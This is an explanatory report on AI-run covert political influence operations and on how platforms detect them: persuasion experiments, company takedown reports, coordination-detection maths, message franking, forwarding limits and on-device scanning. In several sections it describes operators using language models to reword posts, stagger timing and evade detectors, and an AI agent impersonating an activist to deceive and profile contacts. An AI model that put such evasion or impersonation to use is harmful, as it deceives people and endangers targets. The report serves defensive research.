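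AI is not always cheaper than human labour. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 scam insiders. All of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, but none described an operation that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the forced labour of trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a model. Political operators who pay normal wages would save more by switching to AI, and the price of using models is falling.

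The hardest step is getting people to talk about politics at all. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic count from the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms, when elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. They add that people who do raise politics are probably the most engaged, who are also the hardest to persuade.

If few people are willing to talk, the average effect is small, even if the AI argues very well. Suppose a persona messages 1,000 people and 100 of them talk for as long as the participants in the 2026 contests did. A 13.9-point shift among those 100 is an average of 1.4 points across all 1,000. If the shift fades as it did in the follow-up, about 0.2 points of that average remain after some months. An operator who keeps people in a channel can repeat the conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of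 repeated conversations to future research.

Distrust limits AI persuasion less than one might expect, at least when the target learns only that the writer is an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. However, Velez and colleagues cite work by DiGiuseppe and Robison showing that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. Operators would therefore probably be hurt more if targets discovered who sponsored the messages than if they discovered that an AI wrote them. Someone who learns that a friend of three months never existed may react much more strongly than someone who reads a label, but labelling experiments do not test that.

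### What exposed operations have achieved

In July 2025, the research company OpenMinds and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported on 3,634 Telegram accounts that posted AI-written comments aimed at people in occupied Ukraine. Comments under a channel's posts reach people who have already joined the channel, so the operators did not need to build a private audience of their own.

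DFRLab and OpenMinds counted accounts and comments, which measures how hard the operators worked but not how many residents read the comments or changed their minds. Asking residents would not settle either question, because people living under occupation have good reason to hide their political views. A stream of comments may also influence people differently from a conversation, by making an opinion look common without arguing for it.

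Anthropic found a clearer case of AI in private political conversation, in an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an AI agent imitate a real activist's writing, using about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts, and then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The operators also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of them at once.

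The contacts already knew the activist, so this operation did not have to win a stranger's trust. The experiments provide little evidence about such a case, because their participants had never met the people or models they talked to. Anthropic gives no evidence that any contact changed a political view. The conversations put people in danger whether or not they persuaded anybody, because the operators used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

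AI companies usually rate an operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. It has six categories. Category One means that the content stayed in one community on one platform, and Category Four means that it reached mainstream media. The highest categories require wide public attention or an effect on policy. Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026 and rated eight:

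| Category | Operations |
|---|---|
| One | Mass-produced tweets about Kenyan politics |
| Two | A French advertising agency's fake news sites; a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters; the Iranian exile operation |
| Three | Campaigns by Iranian state institutions; fake news for rural Bangladesh; a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
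| Four | Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic |

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The highest-rated operation got its reach from a radio station that was already on air. Russian state media, which Anthropic did not rate, also had existing audiences.

OpenAI's ratings from February 2026 need the same care. Facebook posts by the operation that defended the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev typically got fewer than ten reactions. A Russian operation called "No Bell" had one Page with about 3,000 followers and three with almost none. OpenAI judged that both had little impact on social media, but placed them at the low end of Category Four because news sites in Argentina and Africa had published their articles. Many of the African articles carried the name of an academic who apparently does not exist.

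Low ratings are good evidence that an operation's public posts did not spread, but poor evidence about private persuasion, because the scale measures how content spreads between communities and a successful one-to-one chat stays private. The Iranian exile operation got its Category Two rating for the media outlets and accounts that distributed its material. The rating would have been the same even if the false activist had changed every contact's mind. Companies also catch some operations before they have an audience, and those operations look ineffective even if their methods were good.

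### Paid participants and deceived targets

The experiments probably overstate an operation's average effect on the people it contacts. Their participants had agreed to take part and had a reason to keep reading, while an operator's targets can ignore the first message, mute the group or block the sender. Researchers also usually measure opinions within minutes of the chat, when the effect is strongest, and ask about policies on which many people have no firm view.

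Other differences favour the operator. An operator can spend months on one person, pretend to be a friend and drop anyone who seems sceptical. People who follow a link into a private channel are also partly self-selected, so many will already lean towards the operator's side. In the 2026 contests, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who were initially sceptical of a proposal and 3.7 among those who were initially more favourable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that favourable people may have had less room to increase their support.

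With a friendly audience, an operator would often gain more by getting members to forward messages, give money or join a group than by increasing their agreement. The donation experiment and the WhatsApp test are therefore more relevant than the opinion ratings, and the AI beat people by a wide margin in both. But both requests were easy to grant. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is much easier than attending a demonstration or breaking the law.

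Findings about which persuaders work better should apply to deceived targets more reliably than findings about how large the effects are. An AI that writes at human speed can probably match a skilled human operator in a private chat, and a conversation probably persuades more than a forwarded message. Across a large population, the lasting change in opinion is likely to be small, because few people will have the conversation and most of the effect fades. The evidence is weakest for operations in which a persona befriends a few hundred people over months, and fraud cases give the most reason for concern about these operations.

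## Detecting an operation before it leaves the open platform

The posts, adverts and links that lead strangers to a private channel have to be public, so investigators can follow the same trail as a potential recruit. The platform can also see what recruits can't, including which devices the accounts use, when they registered and who paid for the adverts.

Early detection matters because taking down an operation on the open platform doesn't remove the people it has already moved into a private channel. At the hypothetical rate of 500 recruits a month used earlier, an operation that goes unnoticed for two weeks will have moved about 230 people.

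Some operators disguise where a link goes. Adverts for the Social Design Agency's fake local news brands sent people through an intermediate web address and used geofencing, which shows a page only to visitors from chosen places. A reviewer who opens such a link from another country may see nothing wrong, so the platform has to follow it to its final page from the country the advert targets. These redirects can also help connect campaigns. Meta lists similar ones among the features that ANO Dialog's campaigns share with Doppelganger.

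### Coordination detection, step by step

Thirty accounts that post the same Telegram channel invitations in the same weeks look like an organisation, even if each account alone would look like an enthusiastic member. Coordination detection searches for such groups. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), a study of alleged state operations on X, explains that this method assumes genuine users act independently, so their activity should overlap only a little.

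Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general version of the method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* and tried it on Twitter data about subjects including US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation. Investigators first choose a type of behaviour and list what each account did, such as the links, images or hashtags it posted, its reposts or its posting times. They leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.

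Behaviour that looks innocent in one account can reveal coordination across a group. People change their usernames for many reasons, but Pacheco and colleagues found six accounts that had passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts had posed as political fundraisers to take money from both sides.

Next, investigators give rare items more weight, because thousands of unconnected people may share a viral video. A common formula is:

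weight of an item = ln(all accounts / accounts that shared it)

Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 of them shared has a weight of 0.7, and a link that ten shared has a weight of 6.9.

The investigators then calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. Many methods use cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If every item has the same weight and appears once on a list, the formula is:

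similarity = items in common / √(items on list A × items on list B)

Suppose two accounts post 20 links each, and 15 of the links are the same. Their similarity is 15 / √(20 × 20) = 0.75. If the average for unrelated users is 0.02 (an invented figure), which for accounts posting 20 links each means less than half a link in common, the two accounts stand out clearly.

Weighting links by rarity can overturn this result. If 5,000 accounts shared each of the 15 links the two accounts have in common, and only ten shared each of the others, the similarity falls to 0.03. This might happen with two people who follow the same big news stories. If the 15 links are the rare ones and the others are popular, the similarity rises to almost 1, as it might for two accounts that promote the same obscure websites.

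Finally, the investigators connect every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and look for clusters. One similar pair could be a coincidence, but a cluster of ten accounts that all resemble one another contains 45 similar pairs and is less likely to be one. A high threshold misses some members of an operation, and a low one includes bystanders. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect every suspicious cluster, because the method doesn't explain why the accounts behave alike.

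### When AI rewords every post

Suppose the two accounts in the example also posted identical text, and the operator now has a language model reword every post. Their text similarity might fall from 1 to 0.2, but they still share 15 links, so their link similarity stays at 0.75. If one person runs both accounts, they may also post at matching times and from the same phone.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well detectors find AI-written campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel-Gaza and Iran-Israel conflicts, then added campaigns written by a language model so they knew which channels were fake. Each campaign used 5, 10 or 20 channels that mixed ordinary posts with posts pushing a fictional claim. In the table, a score of 1 means the detector ranked every campaign channel above every real one, and 0.5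 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Where it did well | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copied the same post: 1 | Each channel had its own wording: 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts carried the same link: 1 | Posts carried no link: no better than guessing |
| Timing | Channels posted within five minutes of each other: 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts were spread over six hours: 0.42 to 0.54 |
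| Overlapping words | Reworded posts named an invented organisation: 0.86 to 0.93 | Posts spread vague rumours: 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Meaning | Each channel made four campaign posts a day: 1 | Each channel made one a day: 0.87 to 0.94 |

Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that an operator with a language model can remove identical text, shared links and matching posting times without giving anything up. That may be true of a campaign meant only to spread a claim. An operator who wants to move people into a private channel can't just drop the link, because readers would have no way to follow. The operator can instead give each account a different address for the same channel, or wait for people to comment and then message them. A platform can match the different addresses by following each one to the channel it opens, and it can see when a new account messages dozens of strangers.

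The best detector compared the meaning of posts, using a model that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. It found campaigns that posted half in Russian and half in English as easily as campaigns in one language.

The detector struggled when each fake channel made only one campaign post a day. Its score of 0.94 meant that about 12 of the 195 real channels ranked above a typical campaign channel, enough to fill an analyst's list of the ten most suspicious. On average, only one of those ten belonged to the campaign, and when each fake channel also wrote in a distinct voice, usually none did.

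These tests show what an outsider could find in public posts. Telegram also has login records, which might connect channels whose posts aren't similar. But the fake channels had only two weeks of history, while real operations often use older accounts.

### Whether human-like variety defeats detectors

Schroeder and colleagues, who defined AI swarms in their *Science* paper, expect swarms to get past many detectors. Detection generally depends on accounts being suspiciously alike, but AI agents can have different faces, use each community's slang and post at irregular times.

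Every influence network in Meta's August report on the first half of 2026 used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated comments. Meta still found them through behavioural signals, technical indicators and connections between accounts, which it considers hard to mask entirely even with AI.

Meta's report is good evidence that using AI doesn't make a network invisible, but it can't show what share of networks Meta catches, because it leaves out any that escaped. Meta would have published the same ten cases whether 12 networks existed or 100. Meta also describes defenders' advantage as "likely not indefinite".

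Independent discoveries could help estimate how many networks a platform misses. If outside researchers found 20 networks and Meta had already removed 15 of them, Meta would probably be catching about three quarters of the networks that outsiders can find. The estimate would leave out networks that nobody can find. A platform could also add invented campaigns to a copy of its data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, and count how many its detectors catch. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detection continuously and submit it to public audits, which could include this kind of test.

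AI-written text did little to hide the network in one fraud case. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,140 Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams. Detectors that compared reposts or posting times had an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means finding every bot and flagging no other accounts. They did well largely because the bots reposted similar content and posted at different hours from real people.

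The same two methods averaged only 0.53 and 0.76 on 32 older influence campaigns, some of which employed people. Human staff were therefore already varied enough to escape simple detectors. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, AI would let a small team produce the variety that once required a large one.

Ariyarathne and colleagues averaged 0.88 on those campaigns by measuring how accounts change. They wrote each account's activity as a string of letters, such as T for a post and r for a repost, and split it into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour. They then measured how much each session differed from the one before. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change by similar amounts. They trained the method on known members of each campaign, so it is better suited to finding the rest of an exposed operation than to spotting a new one.

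Political accounts on X also seem to be changing as Schroeder and colleagues predict. Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts now post more slowly, and that more of the pro-Russian ones go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would. Its models still found 83% of such accounts, and 86% of the accounts they flagged were correct. But the study left out deep-cover accounts, which are probably the hardest to find and which post only about another country's politics, never mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China.

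AI agents are easy to spot when nobody tells them to vary their behaviour. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a social network in which ten AI agents promoted a political candidate among 40 that played ordinary users. The campaign agents' posts had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for the others, and their reposts overlapped two and a half to three times as much. Agents that did not know who their teammates were still wrote almost as much alike as agents that held planning meetings.

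An operator who wanted variety would ask for it, so this result describes careless operators better than skilled ones. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis also had a language model simulate 100 ordinary channels, which were about 40 times as similar to one another in meaning as real ones. Every detector then failed, because the ordinary channels already looked coordinated. If more people use AI to write their posts, channels on real platforms may also become more alike, which would make comparing meaning less useful.

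Larger simulations could test these possibilities. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built one in *IO Factory* that runs influence campaigns among up to 100,000 AI agents. They argue that investigators can't identify such campaigns from isolated messages and have to study how accounts behave together over time. The simulation measures how much a campaign influences its simulated audience, not whether a platform would catch it.

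Both sides of the dispute therefore recommend looking for coordination. Schroeder and colleagues do not expect any detector to be foolproof, but they want detection to make operations more complex, more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

### What AI companies can see

A company that provides a chatbot can sometimes see an operation before its posts appear. One request for ten short comments about electricity prices is not evidence of an operation, so OpenAI looks for patterns across many requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and asked in Chinese for English comments that would appear to come from Americans. The operators wanted readers to blame data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked for code to automate logins on several social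 media platforms.

The operators uploaded their work reports for ChatGPT to edit. The reports described the team's goals, its backup accounts and its understanding of how Facebook detects coordination. A social media company would have to infer all this from the accounts' behaviour.

OpenAI could also search public platforms for text that its models had written. In a separate case, this led it to X accounts that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. A second group of accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, kept reposting and replying to the first group. OpenAI's models had apparently not written the second group's posts, but both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was investigating false claims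 about itself, but X appears to have suspended the accounts independently.

AI companies lose this view when operators run an open model on their own machines, because no company receives the prompts. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but status reports the user later uploaded suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

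The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, names DeepSeek as one of those models and thinks the group probably used a different model to prepare the campaign. OpenAI learned about this only because a user asked for help editing the reports. If the user had also edited them with a local model, OpenAI would have known only about a refused request.

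### Genuine activists also coordinate

Campaigners share links, agree on hashtags and post at the same time to get attention. In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2021) studied 11 million tweets about the 2019 British general election. Among the 10,782 most active retweeters they found seven coordinated communities, most of which supported political parties. One of the most coordinated, which they consider harmless, was a group of 101 people protesting against the "loan charge", a retrospective tax.

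Researchers scored members' tweets with a program that recognises propaganda to separate harmful communities from harmless ones. Among supporters of tactical voting, the most coordinated members also used the most propaganda, which the researchers take as a sign of harm. But many sincere people write one-sided posts during an election, and the score measures how people argue, not whether they are hiding who they are, as people running an influence operation must.

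Share buttons can also cause false alarms. On many news sites, the button fills in the text of a post, so unrelated readers publish identical messages, as *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) points out. The classifier in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) mistook legitimate communities for state operations, including when people were reacting to real events. Detectors may therefore make more mistakes during a war or an election, when platforms are also under the most pressure to act.

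Errors can also fall unevenly across political groups. In the hardest *TeleTwin* campaign, finding eight of the ten fake channels meant wrongly flagging about 17% of the real ones (roughly 32). The detector that compared meaning flagged 27% of Iran-aligned channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. In a different test, during the June 2025 war, the detector that compared words flagged more than 60% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. These percentages are rough because some groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels.

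On a large platform, even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to an operation, and a detector finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 11% of the rest, roughly the error rates that Ariyarathne and colleagues' results imply. It would flag 880 of the operation's accounts and about 110,000 others. Their test used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, so ordinary accounts made up a much smaller share of those flagged than they would in practice. A platform therefore needs further evidence, such as shared devices or payments, before it punishes anyone.

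### Matching the response to the evidence

Since a wrong warning does much less harm than a wrong ban, a platform can act early on weak evidence if it chooses a mild response:

| What the platform knows | Suitable response | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An account or invitation resembles those of known operations | Warn people before they open the link or reply, and have a person review the account | Some people hesitate over an honest invitation |
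| Several accounts promote the same private channel, but nobody knows who runs them | Refuse their adverts until the advertiser proves its identity, and stop recommending their posts | A real campaign loses some days of publicity |
| A link leads to a scam site or to a channel that an operation controls | Block the link for everyone | Sincere members can't invite others |
| Devices, payments or false identities tie the accounts to one operator | Remove the whole network at once | Real people lose their accounts and must appeal |

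In the *TeleTwin* example, removing all 40 flagged channels would silence 32 real ones to stop eight fakes. A person could review all 40 in a day or two, and the platform could hold back their adverts in the meantime.

Refusing adverts works best when reviewers consider the advertiser as well as the advert. The network that Meta traced to France and Spain spent about $21,400 on adverts. Some were patriotic but not political, apparently to avoid Meta's rules on political advertising. Once the adverts had attracted followers, the operators showed them political posts for free. A reviewer who read only the adverts would have found little to object to. The better evidence was that fake profiles ran the Pages and that other known Russian operations were using the same adverts at the same time.

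Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. This suits uncertain evidence, because a mislabeled post stays online. However, a swarm could submit false feedback to make the system treat the swarm's posts as trustworthy and flag those of its opponents.

Platforms can also contact people who have already encountered an operation. After removing terrorist networks in Pakistan and Colombia, Meta sent prevention messages to about 130,000 younger users in Pakistan and 20,000 in Colombia who were connected to the removed accounts. It wrote the messages with local civil society groups. These figures don't measure how many people turned away from the networks.

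A platform that removes an influence operation may have a record of who clicked the link to the private channel, and it could tell those people who ran the operation. This would reach some of the people still in the channel after the takedown, without the messaging service's help. It would also remind people who had clicked once and forgotten about the channel, and a few of them might go back to look.

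## Detection and limits inside private channels

Once someone joins a private channel on another service, the open platform can't see what they do there, but the messaging service and the people in the chat can still act. Telegram could run the same detectors on messages in its ordinary groups that open platforms run on public posts. Nobody outside an encrypted WhatsApp or Signal group can read its messages, so detection there relies on metadata and whatever members choose to share.

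Most of the evidence on these tools comes from spam, harassment and false news in group chats. Very little comes from covert political operations, and almost none from AI personas that talk to people one to one.

### Account and group metadata

WhatsApp can assess an account by how fast it acts, without reading its messages. Its 2019 white paper *Stopping Abuse* gives the example of an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering. Accounts that rapidly create dozens of groups also stand out. At the time, WhatsApp was banning about two million accounts a month, more than three quarters of them without a recent user report. The bans covered every kind of bulk sender, and WhatsApp did not say how many were political.

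Operators can easily add members to groups more slowly. Inga Trauthig, who interviewed propagandists for the New York University study *Covert Campaigns*, told Hendrix (2024), in *Secure Messaging Apps and Election Integrity*, that they now wait about ten seconds between additions instead of one. At that pace, filling a WhatsApp group of 1,024 people takes nearly three hours instead of 17 minutes, which is still fast enough for a campaign that starts months before an election. Trauthig added that Telegram did less than WhatsApp to stop automated group creation.

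Operators can also spread the work over more accounts. The Partnership for Information and Democracy points out that one person can run dozens of personas if a service accepts virtual phone numbers or allows several accounts on a device. It recommends limiting the number of accounts per device, which would make an operator buy more phones. Services also let business accounts send messages in bulk, and some operators register as small companies or news outlets to get past the spam filters.

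Metadata also reveals a lot about innocent people. A Brazilian bill would have required messaging companies to keep it, and the campaign group Data Privacy Brazil objected that the time, date and participants of a conversation reveal as much as its content. The bill was withdrawn after pressure from civil society groups. Signal avoids this problem by keeping almost no metadata, but Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat told Hendrix that Signal had said it would not know about criminal activity on its service and could do nothing about it.

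### Why most flagged groups are innocent

Suppose a service hosts 1,000,000 groups and an operation runs 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of the operation's groups and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 of the operation's groups and 9,999 unrelated groups, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

The same problem affects detectors on open platforms, but there a reviewer can read a flagged account's posts. A reviewer checking a flagged WhatsApp group sees its name, description, picture and members' phone numbers. If each group had 50 members, banning every flagged group would cut off innocent groups with about 500,000 members in total.

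For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 innocent groups, or about one in 11,000. A service is more likely to reach that rate by combining several signals. The table assumes that each added signal has the same error rates and is independent of the others, so an innocent group that sets off one signal is no more likely than other innocent groups to set off the next.

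| Groups that set off | Run by the operation | Innocent | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two signals | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three signals | 73 | 1 | 99% |

In practice, these signals are rarely independent. An honest party's campaign group may fill quickly through a public link, forward many messages and have members who repeat the same slogans, so it could set off all three. The best additional signal would come from somebody who has read the messages.

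### User reports and message franking

When a member reports a chat, the service receives some of the text. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) explains that encrypted services depend on reports more than open platforms do because they cannot search messages without users' consent. Reporting does not break the encryption, since a participant chooses to share the messages.

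The paper's title gives one reason not to report. Moderators may also see what the person reporting wrote, which would probably be harder for a target who has spent months confiding in a persona than for someone who received a single rude message.

The service also has to know that a report is genuine. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and a political operator might invent messages to get an opponent banned. Message franking, which Facebook introduced for encrypted chats in 2016, lets a provider check a reported message that it could not read when it delivered it. The method uses HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and some data into a short code, here called a tag. It works as follows:

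1. The sender's app creates a random one-time key and calculates a tag from the key and the message.
2. The app encrypts the message and the one-time key together. It sends the tag alongside them, where Facebook can see it.
3. Facebook calculates a stamp from the tag, the sender, the recipient and the time, using a secret key that only Facebook has. It passes everything on to the recipient.
4. The recipient's app decrypts the message and the one-time key and recalculates the tag. If the result differs, the app rejects the message.
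5. To report the message, the recipient sends Facebook the text, the one-time key, the tag and the stamp. Facebook recalculates both codes and compares them.

In symbols:

tag = HMAC(one-time key, message)

stamp = HMAC(Facebook's secret key, tag + sender + recipient + time)

If both codes match, that sender sent exactly that text to that recipient at that time. Facebook cannot work out the text from the tag. A recipient cannot invent a message, because they would need a stamp that only Facebook can make. *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (2023) calls this protection "receiver binding". It calls the check in step 4 "sender binding", because that check stops a sender from delivering a message that the recipient can read but not report.

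*Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart, 2017) gave the first formal account of what a message franking system must guarantee. Later researchers found that Facebook's system did not provide sender binding for attachments, which it encrypted with a different method. A sender could build a picture that the recipient saw but could not successfully report. *SoK: Content Moderation Schemes in End-to-End Encrypted Systems* (2022) explains that this happened because only part of the encrypted data tied the sender to the content. Facebook fixed the flaw.

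Encrypted apps usually try to ensure that nobody can later prove to outsiders what someone wrote. Franking weakens this protection because the sender can no longer deny a message to the provider, though they can still deny it to everyone else. *Outside Looking In* (2022) notes that some encrypted services do not offer franking.

The bigger limitation against a persona that works slowly is that the usual schemes verify one message at a time. "How is your mother after the operation?" is harmless, and so is "I don't think I'll bother voting this year", sent a month later. A moderator has to see both to notice the pattern. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) proposes a design that would let people report parts of a conversation and let moderators verify the content and order of the messages.

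Franking can verify which account sent each message in a conversation, but it does not prove that the sender is a fake persona, because a real neighbour could have written the same words. The provider still needs metadata to see, for example, that the supposed neighbour's phone runs 40 other accounts.

### Tracing forwarded messages

Tracing is meant to find the account that first sent a message. *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart, 2019) describes a system in which each forwarded copy carries an encrypted pointer to the copy before it. When someone reports the message, the provider can follow the pointers back to the first sender, but without a report it learns nothing about the chain.

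Tracing works only if people use the forward button. Someone who copies the text into a new message, or sends a screenshot, starts a new chain. Tracing also can't follow a message from one app to another. If a voter copies a Doppelganger advert from Facebook into a family chat on WhatsApp, tracing on WhatsApp leads back only to the voter.

An operator can evade tracing by getting a sincere supporter to send the first copy of a message. Tracing is therefore more useful for finding the author of a threat than the sponsor of a campaign, and a wrong result could expose an ordinary person to the police.

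### Limits on forwarding and group size

Platforms can limit forwarding without user reports or knowing who is behind a message. WhatsApp said in 2020 that its five-chat limit had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. Some weeks after it restricted highly forwarded messages to one chat at a time, it reported that such messages had fallen by 70%. Both figures come from WhatsApp and count uses of the forward button, so they miss messages that people copied and pasted. They include jokes and prayers as well as propaganda.

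In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues used a simulation to show that forwarding limits slow highly viral messages but do not stop them. They adapted a model of how diseases spread, in which people have either not received the message, received it but not yet passed it on, or started sharing it. They based the simulation on WhatsApp data from Brazil, India and Indonesia.

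Delaying a message can help if it gives fact-checkers time to respond, or if false news about a polling station arrives only after the vote. Delay does little against a theme that an operation repeats for months.

Larger groups have weakened the five-chat limit. Forwarding a message to five groups could reach up to 1,280 people when groups held at most 256, and it can reach up to 5,120 when each group holds 1,024.

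In the interview with Hendrix, Olaizola Rosenblat argued for a more radical limit, in which companies would separate private messaging from mass communication and encrypt one-to-one chats and small groups but not channels or huge groups. She noted that it is hard to think of a physical place where 200,000 people gather in complete privacy. She considers this separation the most necessary of the study's recommendations and the least likely to be adopted.

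The proposal would let providers search the text of the largest groups, but activists under repressive governments also need large private groups. An influence operator could respond by splitting an audience of 200,000 into 200 groups of 1,000. Telegram can already read its large groups, and propagandists still use them, so access to the text helps only if the company acts on it.

### Tiplines, donated chats and public groups

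A tipline is an account that people can send suspicious messages to. Software compares each message with existing fact-checks and replies with a match, or passes the message to a fact-checker. *Tiplines to Uncover Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) compared messages sent to a WhatsApp tipline during India's 2019 election with those in large public groups. The tipline covered the most popular material well, and often received it before it appeared in the public groups.

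Tiplines depend on recipients who already have doubts, and they work best when many people receive the same message. Because they check claims rather than senders, they would miss a persona that spreads accurate news for a hidden sponsor.

Researchers can see more of what happens in private channels if users donate data. Typically, a participant connects a research tool to their WhatsApp account and chooses which group chats to share, and the tool removes names and phone numbers. Garimella and Chauchard (2024), in *How Prevalent Is AI Misinformation?*, used this method with WhatsApp users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and found AI-generated content in only about 1% of 1,858 viral messages. The messages date from 2023, and AI-generated images have improved greatly since. The study also covered only messages that many people had forwarded, which excludes anything an AI persona wrote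 for one person.

Donating a group's data raises an ethical problem, because the other members have not agreed to take part. Donors are also unlikely to be typical users, and members of extremist groups have good reason to leave those groups out of what they donate.

Many researchers avoid these problems by studying groups that anyone can join. The Partnership for Information and Democracy describes two such studies:

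| | Brazil, 2024 local elections (Alafia Lab) | Lebanon (Samir Kassir Foundation, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 35 on WhatsApp and 22 on Telegram, all aligned with the far right | 37 public WhatsApp news groups |
| Main finding | 17% of links in the WhatsApp groups contained disinformation, and 40% of those about the Supreme Court | Some groups impersonated established media, including BBC Arabic |
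| Weakness | Does not show who was behind the links | Reached 59,653 people directly; the larger estimate of three million relies on networks of copied channels |

The Lebanese finding is closer to evidence of influence operations than the Brazilian one, because a group that pretends to be the BBC deceives people about who runs it. Sincere supporters may have posted every false link in the Brazilian groups.

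Public Telegram channels are easier still to study, since software can copy them without anyone joining. OpenMinds and DFRLab found 3,634 accounts in occupied Ukraine because they commented in public. If those accounts had also sent private messages to people who replied, the researchers would not have seen the messages. Public scans work well for finding the part of an operation that recruits people on Telegram, but they don't show what happens to those people afterwards.

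### Scanning on the user's device

Client-side scanning checks a message on the phone, before the app encrypts it or after the recipient's app decrypts it. In the simplest version, software reduces each picture to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of illegal pictures. If it finds a match, the app blocks or reports the picture. Other versions use AI to look for new illegal pictures, or for conversations in which an adult seems to be grooming a child.

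Supporters argue that this protects children without giving the provider access to everyone's messages, because the provider would learn only about matches. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, describes matching known images as effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. Pictures of abuse can circulate for years, so finding old copies also spares the victims further harm.

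Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2021) set out the main objections to scanning every device in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argue that it amounts to bulk interception, because the software inspects people whom nobody suspects. Users cannot check the list of material the software looks for, so a government could add political material without their knowledge. Attackers could also study the software and learn to alter illegal pictures so that they escape detection, or to make innocent ones that match.

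Apple's experience supports the last objection. In 2021 it announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, and within weeks researchers had produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

Supporters and critics of on-device scanning disagree about what counts as a loss of privacy. Supporters take privacy to mean that no person reads your messages, so a scan that reports only matches preserves it for almost everyone. Critics take it to mean control over what your own phone does with your messages, which the scan violates even when nothing matches. The Partnership for Information and Democracy sides with the critics, and also objects to the error rate and to the sensitive data that companies need to train the detectors.

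Scanning is poorly suited to detecting influence operations. No official list of manipulative political messages exists, and a language model can write a new message every time. A detector would have to judge whether a private remark about a politician was part of a campaign, and the government in power would have an interest in the answer.

Scanning images on the phone is more defensible when only the user sees the result. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) found that false images kept circulating in public WhatsApp groups after fact-checkers had debunked them. It proposed that the app compare images on the phone with a list of debunked ones and label any match for the user, without alerting anyone else. The method works only for images that fact-checkers have already seen, and the evidence on whether labels can backfire was inconclusive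 at the time.

### Where the laws stand in late 2026

A temporary European Union law lets messaging providers voluntarily search for child sexual abuse while the EU negotiates a permanent law. The previous version lapsed in April 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, adopted a new one on 23 July. It runs until 3 April 2028.

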